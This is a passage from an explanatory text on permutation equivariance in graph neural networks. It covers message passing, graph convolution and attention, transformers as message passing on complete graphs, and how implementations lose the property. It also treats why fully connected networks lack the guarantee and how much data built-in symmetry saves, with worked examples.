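The function must be the same for every node. If the first node in the list tripled its own feature while the others doubled theirs, the original graph would give (8, 8, 13, 11). After the swap, an equivariant layer would return (11, 8, 13, 8), but this one would return (15, 8, 13, 7), because the extra weight stays with label 1, which now belongs to a different node.

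Some designers deliberately avoid sharing weights. *EdgeNets* (2020) describes networks that learn a separate weight for each edge, and shows that graph convolutions are equivariant because of the way they share parameters. *Graphs, Convolutions, and Neural Networks* (Gama, Isufi and colleagues, 2020) explains that separate weights can capture more local detail, but their number grows with the graph and the layer is no longer equivariant. This can be reasonable if the graph is fixed and each label always refers to the same thing. In one of that paper's experiments, the nodes are 200 particular films.

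A network can share functions across nodes and still treat some nodes differently. One of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues describe, published by David Duvenaud and co-workers in 2015, uses a different weight matrix for each number of neighbours a node can have. Scarselli and colleagues also allow different functions for different kinds of node. Both designs remain equivariant because relabelling a node changes neither its number of neighbours nor its kind.

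Message passing can also be extended safely under these conditions. Jain and colleagues add a memory that all nodes share, a learned version of a priority queue. Nodes can withdraw part of a stored value, and if they request more than the queue holds, each gets a share in proportion to its request. If the queue had served nodes in numerical order, it would have favoured those with low labels, and the proof would not have held.

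These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A network with separate weights is still equivariant if training happens to make the right ones equal, but its design doesn't ensure that.

### Graph convolution and graph attention

In matrix form, the update from the example is H = 2X + AX. Relabelling turns the neighbour sum AX into P(AX), as shown earlier, and 2X into P(2X), so H becomes PH. The update is a simplified version of a well-known layer, the graph isomorphism network, which Navuluru and colleagues write as MLP((1 + ε)H + AH). Here H is the layer's input, and the same small fully connected network (MLP) processes each row. Setting ε to 1 and leaving out the MLP gives the update in the example.

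The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Thomas Kipf and Max Welling uses a weighted sum instead. Its layer is

new H = ReLU(ÂHW).

The learned weight matrix W multiplies H on the right and mixes the features within each node, while P multiplies on the left and reorders the nodes. These operations can be done in either order, since (PH)W = P(HW). The matrix Â has the entry 1/√(d_v d_w) if v and w are neighbours or the same node, and 0 otherwise, where d_v is one more than the number of v's neighbours. These entries depend on how the nodes are connected, not on how they are labelled, so relabelling turns Â into PÂPᵀ. The layer then returns ReLU(PÂPᵀPHW), which equals P times the original output.

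In the example, with W = 1, the tail node gets 4/2 + 3/√8, or about 3.06, whether its label is 4 or 1.

Gama and colleagues prove the same result for a broader family of graph convolutions, which add up several powers of the adjacency matrix or a similar matrix S, each with its own weight:

h₀x + h₁Sx + h₂S²x + …

The k-th power of S carries information over k edges. Relabelling turns S² into PSPᵀPSPᵀ = PS²Pᵀ, and the same holds for higher powers, so every term of the sum is equivariant.

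A graph attention network learns how much weight to give each neighbour. A shared function computes a score s_vw from the states of node v and its neighbour w. Dividing exp(s_vw) by the sum of these terms over v's neighbours gives positive weights that add up to 1. The new state of v is a nonlinear function of the weighted sum of its neighbours' transformed states Wh_w.

Attention is a case of message passing, so the proof applies to it, even though each attention weight depends on all the neighbours at once and M takes only one neighbour at a time. A message can have two parts, exp(s_vw)Wh_w and exp(s_vw). The aggregator adds up each part separately, and U divides the first total by the second.

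Graph attention and EdgeNets both give every edge its own weight, but only graph attention is equivariant by design. It computes the weights from the node states with a shared function, so reordering the nodes reorders the weights in the same way. An EdgeNet instead ties each stored weight to specific node labels.

### Transformers as message passing on a complete graph

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, processes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its central operation is self-attention. From the table of token states X it computes three others, Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V, and returns SV, where

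S = softmax(QKᵀ/√d).

Here d is the number of columns in Q and K. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, so each token's output is a weighted average of the rows of V.

*A Survey of Graph Transformers* (2025) interprets S as the adjacency matrix of a graph in which every token is connected to every other. Joshi's *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (2025) likewise describes the transformer as message passing on a fully connected graph of tokens.

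Self-attention without position information is equivariant. Reordering the tokens with a permutation matrix P turns X into PX, so Q, K and V become PQ, PK and PV. The scores become PQKᵀPᵀ/√d, with rows and columns reordered together. The softmax normalizes each row separately, and the sum it divides by does not depend on the order of the entries, so the attention weights S become PSPᵀ. Multiplying them by PV gives PSV, the original output in the new order. The other parts of a standard transformer layer apply the same function to each token separately, so the whole layer is equivariant.

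On a complete graph, message passing with fixed weights can do little more than the layer aI + b11ᵀ, which combines a node's own value with the sum of all nodes' values. Veličković notes that graph convolutions reduce to Deep Sets in this case, and gives this as a reason to use attention, whose weights depend on the tokens' contents.

Equivariance is a problem for text. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so self-attention alone would compute the same output for "dog" in both. Transformers therefore usually include position encodings. In the original design, these are the rows of a table E, one for each position, which the model adds to the token states X. The input is X + E for the original order and PX + E for the new order, but the proof would need the new input to be P(X + E) = PX + PE. These inputs are equal for every P only if all rows of E are the same, in which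 case E contains no information about position.

Language models that generate text break the symmetry in another way. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the result depends on the order of the list, as a running total does. A language model that reads a graph as text is therefore sensitive to the order of the edges in the text.

Graph transformers can use position information without losing equivariance, as long as it describes a node's place in the graph and not its place in the list. In Graphormer, one of the designs that Navuluru and colleagues tabulate, each attention score includes a learned number that depends on how many edges separate the two nodes. Relabelling the nodes reorders these distances in the same way, so the distance matrix D becomes PDPᵀ and the proof still holds.

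### How an implementation can lose the property

The equations guarantee equivariance only if the program follows them, and there are several easy ways to let node order back in.

An aggregator that reads the neighbours in sequence can give a different result when the nodes are relabelled. One such aggregator halves the running value before adding each new feature. For node 3 in the example, the neighbours' features in storage order are 1, 2 and 4, so the running value is 1, then 2.5, then 5.25. Swapping labels 1 and 4 changes the order to 4, 2, 1, and the result becomes 3.

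A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a learned rule of this kind. It reads a list one item at a time and updates an internal memory after each. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) introduced GraphSAGE, a graph network that offers an LSTM as one of its aggregators, and acknowledges that the LSTM is not permutation invariant. GraphSAGE therefore feeds the neighbours to the LSTM in random order, which *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) describes as a way to minimise the effect of order. The random order removes any systematic bias towards low or high labels, but two runs on the same graph can still give different outputs.

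*Adversarial Permutation Guided Node Representations for Link Prediction* (2020) goes further by training the LSTM on neighbour orders chosen by an adversary. According to the paper, the LSTM is still only as invariant as training can make it. GraphSAGE also has a trainable aggregator that is exactly invariant without such training. It passes each neighbour's state through the same small trained layer, then takes the maximum of each output number across the neighbours.

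Sequential units elsewhere in the network do not break equivariance. One model that Gilmer and colleagues describe uses a gated recurrent unit, a relative of the LSTM, as its update function U. The unit processes the rounds of message passing in sequence, and the order of the rounds does not depend on how the nodes are numbered.

Neighbours can also have a real order. Scarselli and colleagues describe a graph whose nodes are regions of an image, where each region's neighbours can be listed clockwise. For such graphs, they use a version of their network that takes each neighbour's position in the order as an input. This order comes from the image and stays the same when someone renumbers the regions, so using it doesn't conflict with equivariance.

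Using node indices as features is a second way to lose the property. Suppose a program for the running example regenerates the features from the current labels. After the swap, the features are again (1, 2, 3, 4), although the tail is now node 1. The outputs become (5, 11, 13, 13) instead of (11, 8, 13, 7), and their sum is 42 instead of 39. Every layer is still equivariant, but the network now receives a different graph. The same thing happens if a program learns a separate list of numbers for each node index and uses it as the node's input.

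Random sampling weakens equivariance less severely. To save memory on large graphs, GraphSAGE can aggregate a random sample of each node's neighbours. If every neighbour is equally likely to be in the sample, the probabilities of the outputs don't depend on the labels, but a single run on the relabelled graph may still give a different result. A program that always took the first ten neighbours in storage order would not have even this weaker guarantee.

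Finally, a computer rounds even a simple sum to the nearest number it can store, as Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) point out in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*. The result can therefore depend on the order of addition. In standard double precision, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding them from right to left gives 0.6. Graphics processors may change the order from one run to the next even if the nodes keep the same labels.

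These rounding errors are usually tiny, and they occur only in sums of three or more terms, because a + b and b + a always round to the same number. Taking a maximum avoids them because it returns one of its inputs unchanged. The sums in the running example also avoid them, because computers store small whole numbers exactly.

### An untrained network and graphs of a new size

Yidi Qi's tutorial in the same set measures how well equivariance holds in practice. Its graphs are quivers, which are directed graphs that can have several arrows between the same two nodes. An operation called mutation transforms a quiver at a chosen node k. It adds an arrow from i to j for every path i → k → j, then reverses all arrows at k, and finally cancels pairs of opposite arrows between the same two nodes.

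The tutorial starts from two quiver shapes, a path (type A) and a path with a fork at one end (type D), and applies 5 to 25 random mutations to each. The resulting quivers no longer resemble the originals, and the network must classify each one by its original type.

The network has four message-passing layers, a sum readout and 17,696 parameters. It adds up the messages from incoming and outgoing arrows separately, because the direction of an arrow can affect the type. All nodes start with the same constant features, so the arrows are the network's only source of information.

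When Qi compared the outputs for a test quiver and a relabelled copy, the largest difference was exactly 0.0 for both the node states and the final scores. This was true before any training, as expected, because the proof holds for any weights.

The measured difference was exactly zero, although rounding on a real computer could have produced a small error without contradicting the proof. The measurement covers one small quiver, and nodes with only one or two incoming arrows leave little room for rounding errors. Larger and denser graphs may well show differences in the last digits. The tutorial says that a network without built-in equivariance would only ever be approximately equivariant, but it includes no such network trained on the quivers for comparison.

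Qi then trained the network on 800 quivers with 7 or 8 nodes and tested it on 100 quivers with 9 nodes. It classified all the training quivers correctly and 99% of the larger ones. The tutorial attributes this to locality, meaning that the network learns a rule about neighbourhoods that does not depend on the size of the graph.

Equivariance alone would not explain this result, because it relates a graph only to its own relabellings, which all have the same number of nodes. It does not determine what happens when a node is added. A network can also run on graphs of any size without being equivariant, as GraphSAGE does with an LSTM aggregator. Duvenaud's network is equivariant, but if no training graph has a node with six neighbours, it has no trained weights for such a node. Even an equivariant network that can run at every size may be inaccurate at a size it wasn't trained on, as Maron and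 colleagues found when they trained networks to sum a table's diagonal.

Because message passing is local, each node's output depends only on its own feature and those of its neighbours, so adding a node changes few of the existing outputs. If we attach a fifth node, with feature 5, to the end of the tail in the running example, nodes 1, 2 and 3 keep their outputs of 7, 8 and 13 because their neighbours haven't changed. Node 4's output rises from 11 to 16, and the new node gets 2 × 5 + 4 = 14. A rule that works for the old neighbourhoods therefore still works for most of the new graph. The readout is less stable, because the sum rises from 39 to 58, which could be outside the range on which the rest of the network was trained.

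Going from 8 nodes to 9 is also a small increase. After four layers, a node's state can reflect only nodes up to four edges away, but the ends of a 9-node path are eight edges apart. The tutorial doesn't establish whether the network would stay accurate on much larger quivers, or whether four layers would eventually be too few.

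## Why a fully connected network has no such guarantee

Unlike message passing, which is equivariant for any weights, a fully connected network is equivariant only for certain weights, and neither random initialization nor training is guaranteed to produce them.

A fully connected network takes a graph as one long list of numbers. Hamilton (2020) notes in *Graph Representation Learning* that its output therefore depends on the arbitrary order in which the nodes are listed.

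### One unit and six possible edges

Four nodes allow six possible edges. List them in the order 12, 13, 14, 23, 24, 34, and write 1 for an edge that is present and 0 for one that is absent. This list holds the same information as A without storing each edge twice. Now take a linear unit with the weights 1 to 6 and feed it the triangle with a tail, first as originally stored and then with labels 1 and 4 swapped:

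```
Possible edge             12  13  14  23  24  34    Output
Weight                     1   2   3   4   5   6
Original labels            1   1   0   1   0   1        13
Labels 1 and 4 swapped     0   1   0   1   1   1        17
```

The graph is the same, but the output rises from 13 to 17. The swap moves edge (1,2) from a position with weight 1 to position (2,4), which has weight 5. Edges (1,3) and (3,4) trade places, so their combined contribution stays the same.

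The output ranges from 10 to 18 over the 12 matrices that describe this graph. But for a square, the unit returns 14 for every node order. A square lacks two possible edges that have no node in common, and the weights for every such pair happen to add up to 7. Someone who tested the unit only on squares would wrongly conclude that it was invariant.

The unit is invariant for all graphs only if its six weights are equal, because when a graph has a single edge, the unit returns the weight at that edge's position, and relabelling can move the edge to any of the six positions. If each weight is w, the output is w times the number of edges, so an invariant linear unit can only count edges.

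Sharing weights between nodes is not enough to guarantee equivariance. Suppose the same unit, with weights 1 to 4, is applied to each node's row of A. Node 2 has neighbours 1 and 3, so its row is (1, 0, 1, 0) and its output is 1 + 3 = 4. After the swap, its neighbours are 3 and 4, so its row is (0, 0, 1, 1) and its output is 3 + 4 = 7. The output changes because the entries within each row still follow the node order, so the swap pairs them with different weights.

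### Why training need not find symmetric weights

The unit's six weights are a point in six-dimensional space, where the invariant settings form a line. If the starting weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution such as a Gaussian, the probability that they fall exactly on that line is zero.

*Optimization Dynamics of Equivariant and Augmented Neural Networks* (Nordenfors, Ohlsson and Flinth, 2023) treats the equivariant layers as a linear subspace of all possible layers. For a layer that maps one 4 × 4 table to another, this subspace has 15 dimensions out of 256. An equivariant network is then a fully connected network whose weights are restricted to this subspace.

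There are trivial exceptions. If all six weights are negative and a ReLU follows, the unit returns 0 for every graph.

Training doesn't have to move the weights onto the line either. Suppose that the task is to count edges and the only training example is the triangle with a tail in its original order, with the correct answer 4. The unit starts with an output of 13. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it lowers the weights of the four edges that are present by the same amount, 2.25 each, and leaves the other two alone:

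```
Possible edge             12     13    14    23    24    34
Before training            1      2     3     4     5     6
After training         -1.25  -0.25     3  1.75     5  3.75
```

The output is now exactly 4 and the training error is zero. Swapping labels 1 and 4 changes the output to 10.25. Infinitely many weight settings fit this example perfectly, but only the one with all weights equal to 1 is invariant. The loss is no lower for that setting than for the others, because it measures only the errors on the training graphs with their nodes in the stored order.

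More examples would narrow the choice, and a unit trained on enough different orders of this graph would have to count edges. But a real network has many more weights, and a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Nordenfors and colleagues write that it is "far from clear" that minimising the ordinary loss yields an equivariant network, even if the function that generated the answers is equivariant.

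### Graphs of other sizes

The unit has six weights, so it can't read a graph with five nodes, which has ten possible edges. In slides for a Stanford course on machine learning with graphs, Leskovec (2021) lists this limit and sensitivity to node order as separate objections to feeding the adjacency matrix to an ordinary network.

The usual workaround is padding, which sets a maximum graph size and fills unused positions with zeros, though graphs above that size still don't fit. With room for six nodes, the network has 15 inputs, one for each possible edge. If four-node graphs always occupy the first four places, 9 of those inputs are zero for every four-node graph. Gradient descent doesn't change a first-layer weight when its input is zero, so only graphs with more than four nodes can train the weights at those 9 positions.

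Putting the four nodes anywhere among the six places would train all the weights, but it would also raise the number of possible arrangements from 24 to 360. Padding also makes an isolated node look the same as an empty place, unless the node's features or an extra input distinguish the two.

### What the network can represent

A fully connected network can still compute an invariant function. Twelve hidden units are enough to recognise the triangle with a tail in any node order, one for each of the 12 matrices. Each unit adds the inputs for the four edges that should be present, subtracts the inputs for the two that should be absent, subtracts 3, and applies a ReLU. It returns 1 if the graph matches its matrix exactly. Each missing or extra edge lowers the total by 1, so the unit returns 0 for every other graph. The sum of the 12 units is therefore 1 for a triangle with a tail and 0 for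 any other graph.

The whole network is exactly invariant, although none of its hidden units is. Relabelling the graph only changes which of the 12 units responds.

If we delete one of the 12 units, the network still gives the right answer for 63 of the 64 possible four-node adjacency matrices. It fails on one ordering of a graph that it recognises in 11 other orderings. If that ordering is missing from the training data, the fault doesn't affect the training error.

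A general theorem guarantees that such networks exist for other functions too. With enough hidden units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs as closely as desired on any closed and bounded region. The hidden units can use any continuous nonlinearity that isn't a polynomial. Yarotsky (2018) uses this version of the theorem, which Allan Pinkus published in 1999, in *Universal approximations of invariant maps by neural networks*. Applying the theorem to each output separately extends it to functions with one output per node, including every continuous equivariant function on graphs of a fixed size.

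The theorem implies approximate symmetry. If a network is within ε of an invariant function for every order of a graph, its outputs for any two orders differ by at most 2ε. This bound requires accuracy on every order, but training directly controls the error only on the orders in the training set. The theorem also doesn't establish how many units a network needs or whether training will find the right weights. Recognising a ten-node graph with no automorphisms by the method above would take 10! = 3,628,800 hidden units, though other designs may need far fewer.

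Yarotsky points out that a network of this form generally breaks the symmetry of the invariant function it approximates. Averaging the network's output over all the symmetries makes it exactly invariant without increasing the worst-case error. In the example, the unit with weights 1 to 6 has an average output of 14 over all 24 relabellings, which is 3.5 times the number of edges. *Decomposition of Equivariant Maps via Invariant Maps* (2024) similarly treats fully connected networks as a universal class with no symmetry of their own, which averaging can make invariant. But the average over all relabellings of n nodes has n! terms, so it quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

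A fully connected network can therefore represent a permutation-equivariant function, but its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will learn one. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) makes the same point about images. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A wide enough fully connected network can imitate it by setting some weights to zero and making others equal. Any proof that the convolutional network learns from fewer examples must therefore take the training algorithm into account.

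### When the training algorithm is equivariant

Fully connected networks do have a symmetry of this kind, but it belongs to their training. Let L be a learning algorithm and S a training set of inputs with their correct answers. L[S] is the function that the algorithm learns from S, and L[S](x) is its prediction for a new input x. Let g be some transformation of the inputs, such as a fixed reordering, and let gS be the training set after applying g to every input and leaving the answers alone. Li and colleagues call the algorithm equivariant if

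L[gS](gx) = L[S](x) for every S, x and g.

Transforming all the training and test inputs in the same way leaves the predictions unchanged. When training involves random choices, the predictions with and without the transformation only need to have the same probability distribution.

The equivariance of a training algorithm differs from the equivariance of a network, which concerns one function with fixed weights. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, call the two "distinct concepts" and give an example. Rotating the input of a trained fully connected network generally changes its output. But if the network starts from Gaussian weights and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, rotating all the data does not affect how well it learns.

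The idea goes back to Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, a paper about learning when most inputs are irrelevant. Ng listed neural networks among the algorithms that are indifferent to rotations of the data, without giving a proof. He showed that any such algorithm can need a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even if only one input matters. His definition excludes reflections, and therefore also the swap of two inputs, which is a reflection. Li and colleagues cover both, and they list conditions under which training a fully connected network is equivariant:

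| Change to all inputs | Optimiser | Starting weights of the first layer | Penalty on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Adam, AdaGrad | Independent draws from one distribution | Any ℓp norm |
| Flipping the signs of some inputs | Adam, AdaGrad | Draws from a symmetric distribution | Any ℓp norm |
| Rotation or reflection | SGD, with or without momentum | Independent Gaussian draws | ℓ2 norm |
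| Any invertible linear map | Newton's method | All zero | None |

Adam and AdaGrad are popular variants of SGD that adjust the step size for each weight separately. An ℓp norm measures the overall size of the weights, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The reordering row matters most for graphs, and its conditions are the easiest to meet. SGD meets them too, since every reordering is a rotation or a reflection. Abbe and Boix-Adserà state that SGD doesn't need Gaussian starting weights for this, as long as the first-layer weights are drawn independently from the same distribution.

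### Why gradient descent has this property

Li and colleagues explain the argument with linear regression, where the prediction is wᵀx and each step of gradient descent changes the weights to

w − η Σ (wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the training examples. Suppose that a second person runs the same algorithm but sees every input as Ux, where U is a matrix that reorders, rotates or reflects. Suppose also that this person starts with the weights Uw.

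1. The predictions agree at the start, because UᵀU is the identity matrix and so (Uw)ᵀ(Ux) = wᵀx.
2. The errors therefore agree too, and each step changes the second person's weights by U times the change in the original weights.
3. The second person's weights are thus still U times the original ones after the step. By induction this holds after every step, and the predictions always agree.

In practice, the second person would start from random weights rather than from Uw. But if the starting weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and equal variance, Uw is exactly as likely as w, so the two people's predictions have the same distribution. If U only reorders the inputs, this holds for independent draws from any single distribution.

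The argument carries over to deep networks because only the first layer acts directly on the input. If W₁ is its weight matrix, then W₁x = (W₁Uᵀ)(Ux), so changing the first-layer weights to W₁Uᵀ cancels the change to the data, and every later layer receives the same values.

Adam is equivariant to reordering but not to rotation because it scales each weight's step according to that weight's past gradients. Reordering the weights reorders their gradient histories in the same way. But a rotation mixes several weights together, and their separate histories don't combine in the same way.

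### A large gap on an image task

An equivariant algorithm does equally well on every transformed version of a task, so if it can learn one version from a given number of examples, it can learn any other version from the same number. If there are many versions and they differ greatly, that number must be large.

Li and colleagues use this to show that fully connected networks can need far more training examples than convolutional ones. In their task, an input is a list of 2d random Gaussian numbers, and the label records which half of the list has the larger sum of squares. Any learner that is equivariant under rotations and reflections needs Ω(d²) examples (at least a constant times d²) to get below a certain error rate. A two-layer convolutional network needs only O(1) examples, a number that doesn't grow with d.

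The d² comes from counting the rotated versions of the task, some of which are described by a d × d rotation matrix with d(d − 1)/2 free parameters. Each label is a yes or no, so it provides at most one bit of information, and identifying the right version takes on the order of d² labels. The convolutional network needs fewer labels because its design already treats each half of the list as a unit.

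This result concerns data laid out like images, not graphs, and the task is simplified even as a model of images. In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object that real images contain a local pattern, such as a cat, that can appear anywhere against an uninformative background, while this task has no such pattern.

A second task from Li and colleagues is closer to the situation in graphs because its proof uses only reorderings, so the result also covers Adam. Each input is a row of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the network must tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one pixel between them. Any learner that is equivariant under reordering needs at least d/10 examples to bring its expected error down to 1/4, while the number a convolutional network needs again doesn't grow with d. With few examples,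 many pixels are black in every training image. The data doesn't distinguish these pixels from one another, so the learner can't tell which of them is next to a given pixel and which is two away.

### What this means for graphs

If we apply any single reordering of the six possible edges to every flattened adjacency matrix in the training and test data, a fully connected network that starts from independent, identically distributed weights will do as well on the scrambled data as on the original. This follows directly from the definition of an equivariant algorithm.

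There are 6! = 720 such reorderings, and only 24 of them correspond to relabelling the nodes. Each of the other 696 turns some graphs into different ones, and most of them change which entries share a node. For example, exchanging the entries for 23 and 24 turns the triangle with a tail into a square. Making this exchange throughout a dataset would ruin it for a graph network, which would receive different graphs with the original answers. The scrambled dataset is exactly as easy or hard for the fully connected network to learn as the original.

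The network's design therefore makes no use of the fact that entries (i, j) and (j, k) share node j, so the network has to learn any such relationship from the examples. Suppose the task is to decide whether two edges share a node, and the possible edges 13 and 34 are absent from every training graph. Exchanging those two entries then leaves the training set unchanged. By the definition, the network's predictions for a graph with edges 12 and 13 must have the same distribution as its predictions for a graph with edges 12 and 34, although the correct answer is yes for the first graph and no for the second. A message-passing network can tell the two graphs apart, because only the first contains a node with two neighbours.

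Detecting triangles is harder for the same reason. A triangle is a set of three entries, one per edge. A ten-node graph has 45 possible edges and 14,190 ways to choose three of them, but only 120 of those choices form triangles. A fully connected network starts training with no built-in distinction between those 120 sets and the rest.

Some invariant functions are easy to represent but provably hard to train for, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. One example is the sum, modulo 8 (the remainder after dividing by 8), of a graph's entries when each possible edge is recorded as +1 if present and −1 if absent. This sum depends only on the number of edges, so relabelling the nodes can't change it. For random inputs and slightly noisy answers, Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that SGD can't train a fully connected network to compute this function accurately in time that grows only polynomially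 with the number of inputs, provided the first-layer weights start as independent draws from a symmetric distribution.

The proof uses sign flips. An algorithm that could learn the function could also learn it if someone reversed the signs of an unknown set of entries, recording edges as absent and absent edges as present at those positions. Learning the function with these unknown flips is at least as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A network that first counted the edges would only need to learn a function of one number.

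### One relabelling for all graphs or a different one for each

Relabelling the nodes is one way to reorder the entries, so an equivariant training algorithm solves the original problem, but only if the same relabelling applies to every graph. The definition uses a single g for the entire training set and the test input, whereas each graph in a real dataset can come in its own arbitrary order.

The proof cancels the change in the data with a change in the first-layer weights, but a network has only one set of weights. In the running example, the unit with weights (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6) returns 13 for the original order. To return 13 after labels 1 and 4 are swapped, it would need the weights (5, 6, 3, 4, 1, 2). If every graph in the dataset has those labels swapped, training from random weights is as likely to produce the second list as it was to produce the first. If only half of the graphs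 have them swapped, neither list works for every graph.

| Change to the data | Fully connected network | Message-passing network |
|---|---|---|
| One relabelling for all graphs | Learns equally well | Learns the same weights |
| One scrambling of the entries for all graphs | Learns equally well | Receives different graphs |
| A different relabelling for each graph | No guarantee | Learns the same weights |

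The entries for message passing assume an invariant readout, the same starting weights and exact arithmetic. Under these assumptions, reordering the nodes of any training graph doesn't change the network's output for it, whatever the weights are. The loss and its gradient don't change either, so every training step is the same. DSL Lab's *On the Permutation Invariance of Graph Generative Models* notes that such a network doesn't have to be trained on every possible node order.

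Before training, a fully connected network's outputs for a graph and for a relabelled copy have the same distribution over the random starting weights. But any single network has one set of weights, and its two outputs generally differ. Training on graphs in arbitrary orders can reduce that difference, but a graph with n nodes has up to n! distinct orderings, and each training example shows the network only one of them.

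## How much data built-in symmetry saves

The number n! is also the basis of a well-known argument that built-in symmetry saves data. Battaglia and colleagues illustrate it with a solar system of n planets. A network receives a list of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and has to predict the system's centre of mass. The argument runs as follows:

1. The centre of mass doesn't depend on the order of the planets in the list.
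2. A fully connected network that has learned the answer for one order may treat every other order as a new case.
3. There are n! orders.
4. In the worst case, the number of examples the network needs therefore grows exponentially with n.

Ten planets can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and twenty in more than 2 × 10¹⁸, too many for any dataset to cover. An invariant network, such as one that sums a learned function of each planet, gives the same output for every order, so its training data needs only one order of each set of planets.

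Step 2 is the weak point of the argument. The worst case occurs only if a network learns nothing about one node order from another, and whether real learners behave this way depends on the kind of function they fit.

### How much one order reveals about another

A learner that only memorises fits the worst case. Suppose a program stores the right answer for each adjacency matrix in its training data and guesses for all others. Ten nodes allow 45 possible edges, so there are 2⁴⁵ possible matrices, about 35 trillion, but they describe only 12,005,168 graphs that differ by more than node order. A program that recognised relabelled copies would need about 2.9 million times fewer entries to cover every case. This factor is below 10!, about 3.6 million, only because graphs with nontrivial automorphisms have fewer than 10! distinct matrices.

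Linear regression is at the other extreme. Suppose ten planets of equal mass lie on a line. Their centre of mass is the average of their positions, which is a linear function with a weight of 1/10 for each planet. Ten noise-free examples are generally enough to find these weights, and the learned function is correct for all 3,628,800 orderings of the planets. If the model forces all ten weights to be equal, one example is enough, so built-in symmetry reduces the data needed by a factor of 10.

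Polynomials lie between these extremes. A polynomial of degree at most 2 in ten variables has 66 coefficients: one constant, 10 for the variables themselves, 10 for their squares, and 45 for the products of two different variables. If the polynomial doesn't depend on the order of the variables, all coefficients of the same kind must be equal, which leaves only 4. Each noise-free example gives one linear equation for the coefficients, so a learner generally needs 66 examples without the symmetry and 4 with it, about one-sixteenth as many.

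The saving grows with the degree:

| Highest degree, ten variables | All coefficients | Coefficients if order is irrelevant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 66 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 1,001 | 12 | 83 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 139 | 1,329 |
| 20 | 30,045,015 | 2,430 | 12,364 |

The saving approaches 10! as the degree increases. At very high degrees, almost every term raises the ten variables to ten different powers, so reordering the variables produces 10! different terms, which must all share one coefficient. But even at degree 20, where an unrestricted polynomial has 30 million coefficients, 10! is almost 300 times larger than the saving.

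The same count works for graphs. A function of the 45 possible edges of a ten-node graph, built from terms that each multiply at most three different edge entries, has 15,226 coefficients. Such a function can count triangles, for example. If relabelling the nodes must not change its output, the coefficients fall into 9 groups whose members must be equal, which leaves about 1,700 times fewer values to learn. The constant is one group and the single edges are another. Pairs of edges form two groups, depending on whether they share a node, and triples form five, one for each shape that three edges can make.

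A factor of n! is therefore close to what a pure memoriser would save, while learners that fit simple functions save much less.

### An exact result for linear regression

Counting coefficients shows how many noise-free examples a learner needs, but real data are noisy, and a learner might find the symmetry without help. Earlier theory could not rule this out because it mostly gave upper limits on the error, and a smaller upper limit for the symmetric model doesn't prove that its actual error is smaller. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) gave what they believe is the first proof that the benefit of built-in symmetry is greater than zero, and they calculated its exact size for linear regression.

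The function a model has learned is the sum of its average over all relabellings, which is symmetric, and a remainder. Suppose that the correct function is symmetric, that relabelling an input doesn't change how likely it is, and that any noise in the answers is independent of the inputs and averages to zero. Then replacing the model with its average lowers the mean squared test error by exactly the mean square of the remainder. This holds however the model was trained, so averaging its predictions over all relabellings at test time can't increase the expected error under these conditions.

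For the unit with weights 1 to 6 on the six possible edges of a four-node graph, averaging over all relabellings gives every edge the weight 3.5. The remainder has the weights −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. If each edge is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the mean square of the remainder is 4.375. Averaging therefore lowers the unit's error by 4.375 for any invariant target, such as the number of edges or triangles.

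For linear regression, Elesedy and Zaidi also worked out how large the remainder is after training. Suppose that a model takes one number per node, returns one number per node, and learns from m examples, where m is greater than n + 1. The expected difference in test error between ordinary least squares and its averaged version is

σ² (n² − 2) / (m − n − 1).

- σ² is the variance of the noise in each output.
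- n² is the number of weights in an unrestricted linear layer, and 2 is the number of free weights in the equivariant layer aI + b11ᵀ. Their difference, n² − 2, is the number of independent ways in which a weight matrix can break the symmetry.
- m − n − 1 grows with the number of examples. More examples average out more of the noise, so the fitted weights stray less from the symmetric ones.

Take ten nodes, 50 examples and σ² = 1, and measure test error as the sum of the squared errors of all ten outputs. Noise contributes 10 to this error for any model. Ordinary least squares adds 100/39, or about 2.56, while the averaged version adds 2/39, or about 0.05, so the difference is about 2.5. Ordinary least squares would need 1,961 examples, about 39 times as many, to match the averaged version.

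The formula depends on how many weights the symmetry ties together, not on the size of the symmetry group. If the model has a single, invariant output, n² − 2 becomes n − 1, because an unrestricted model has n weights and an invariant one has 1. For a linear model with one output and a list of ten numbers as input, invariance to the ten cyclic shifts forces all ten weights to be equal, so it saves as much data as invariance to all 3,628,800 reorderings.

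The result depends on strong assumptions, namely that the inputs are independent Gaussians with the same variance, the correct function is linear and equivariant, and the noise is independent of the inputs. If there is no noise and m is at least n, the difference is zero, because least squares recovers the correct weights exactly. With noise, the expected difference is infinite when m is within 1 of n, because least squares then fits the noise with very large weights. With fewer examples, the difference is finite again. Symmetry can then help even without noise, because the data no longer determine all the weights.

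The formula compares least squares with its averaged version. A model trained with only the two free weights may do better than the averaged version, so the formula may understate the benefit of symmetry.

### When the full factor appears

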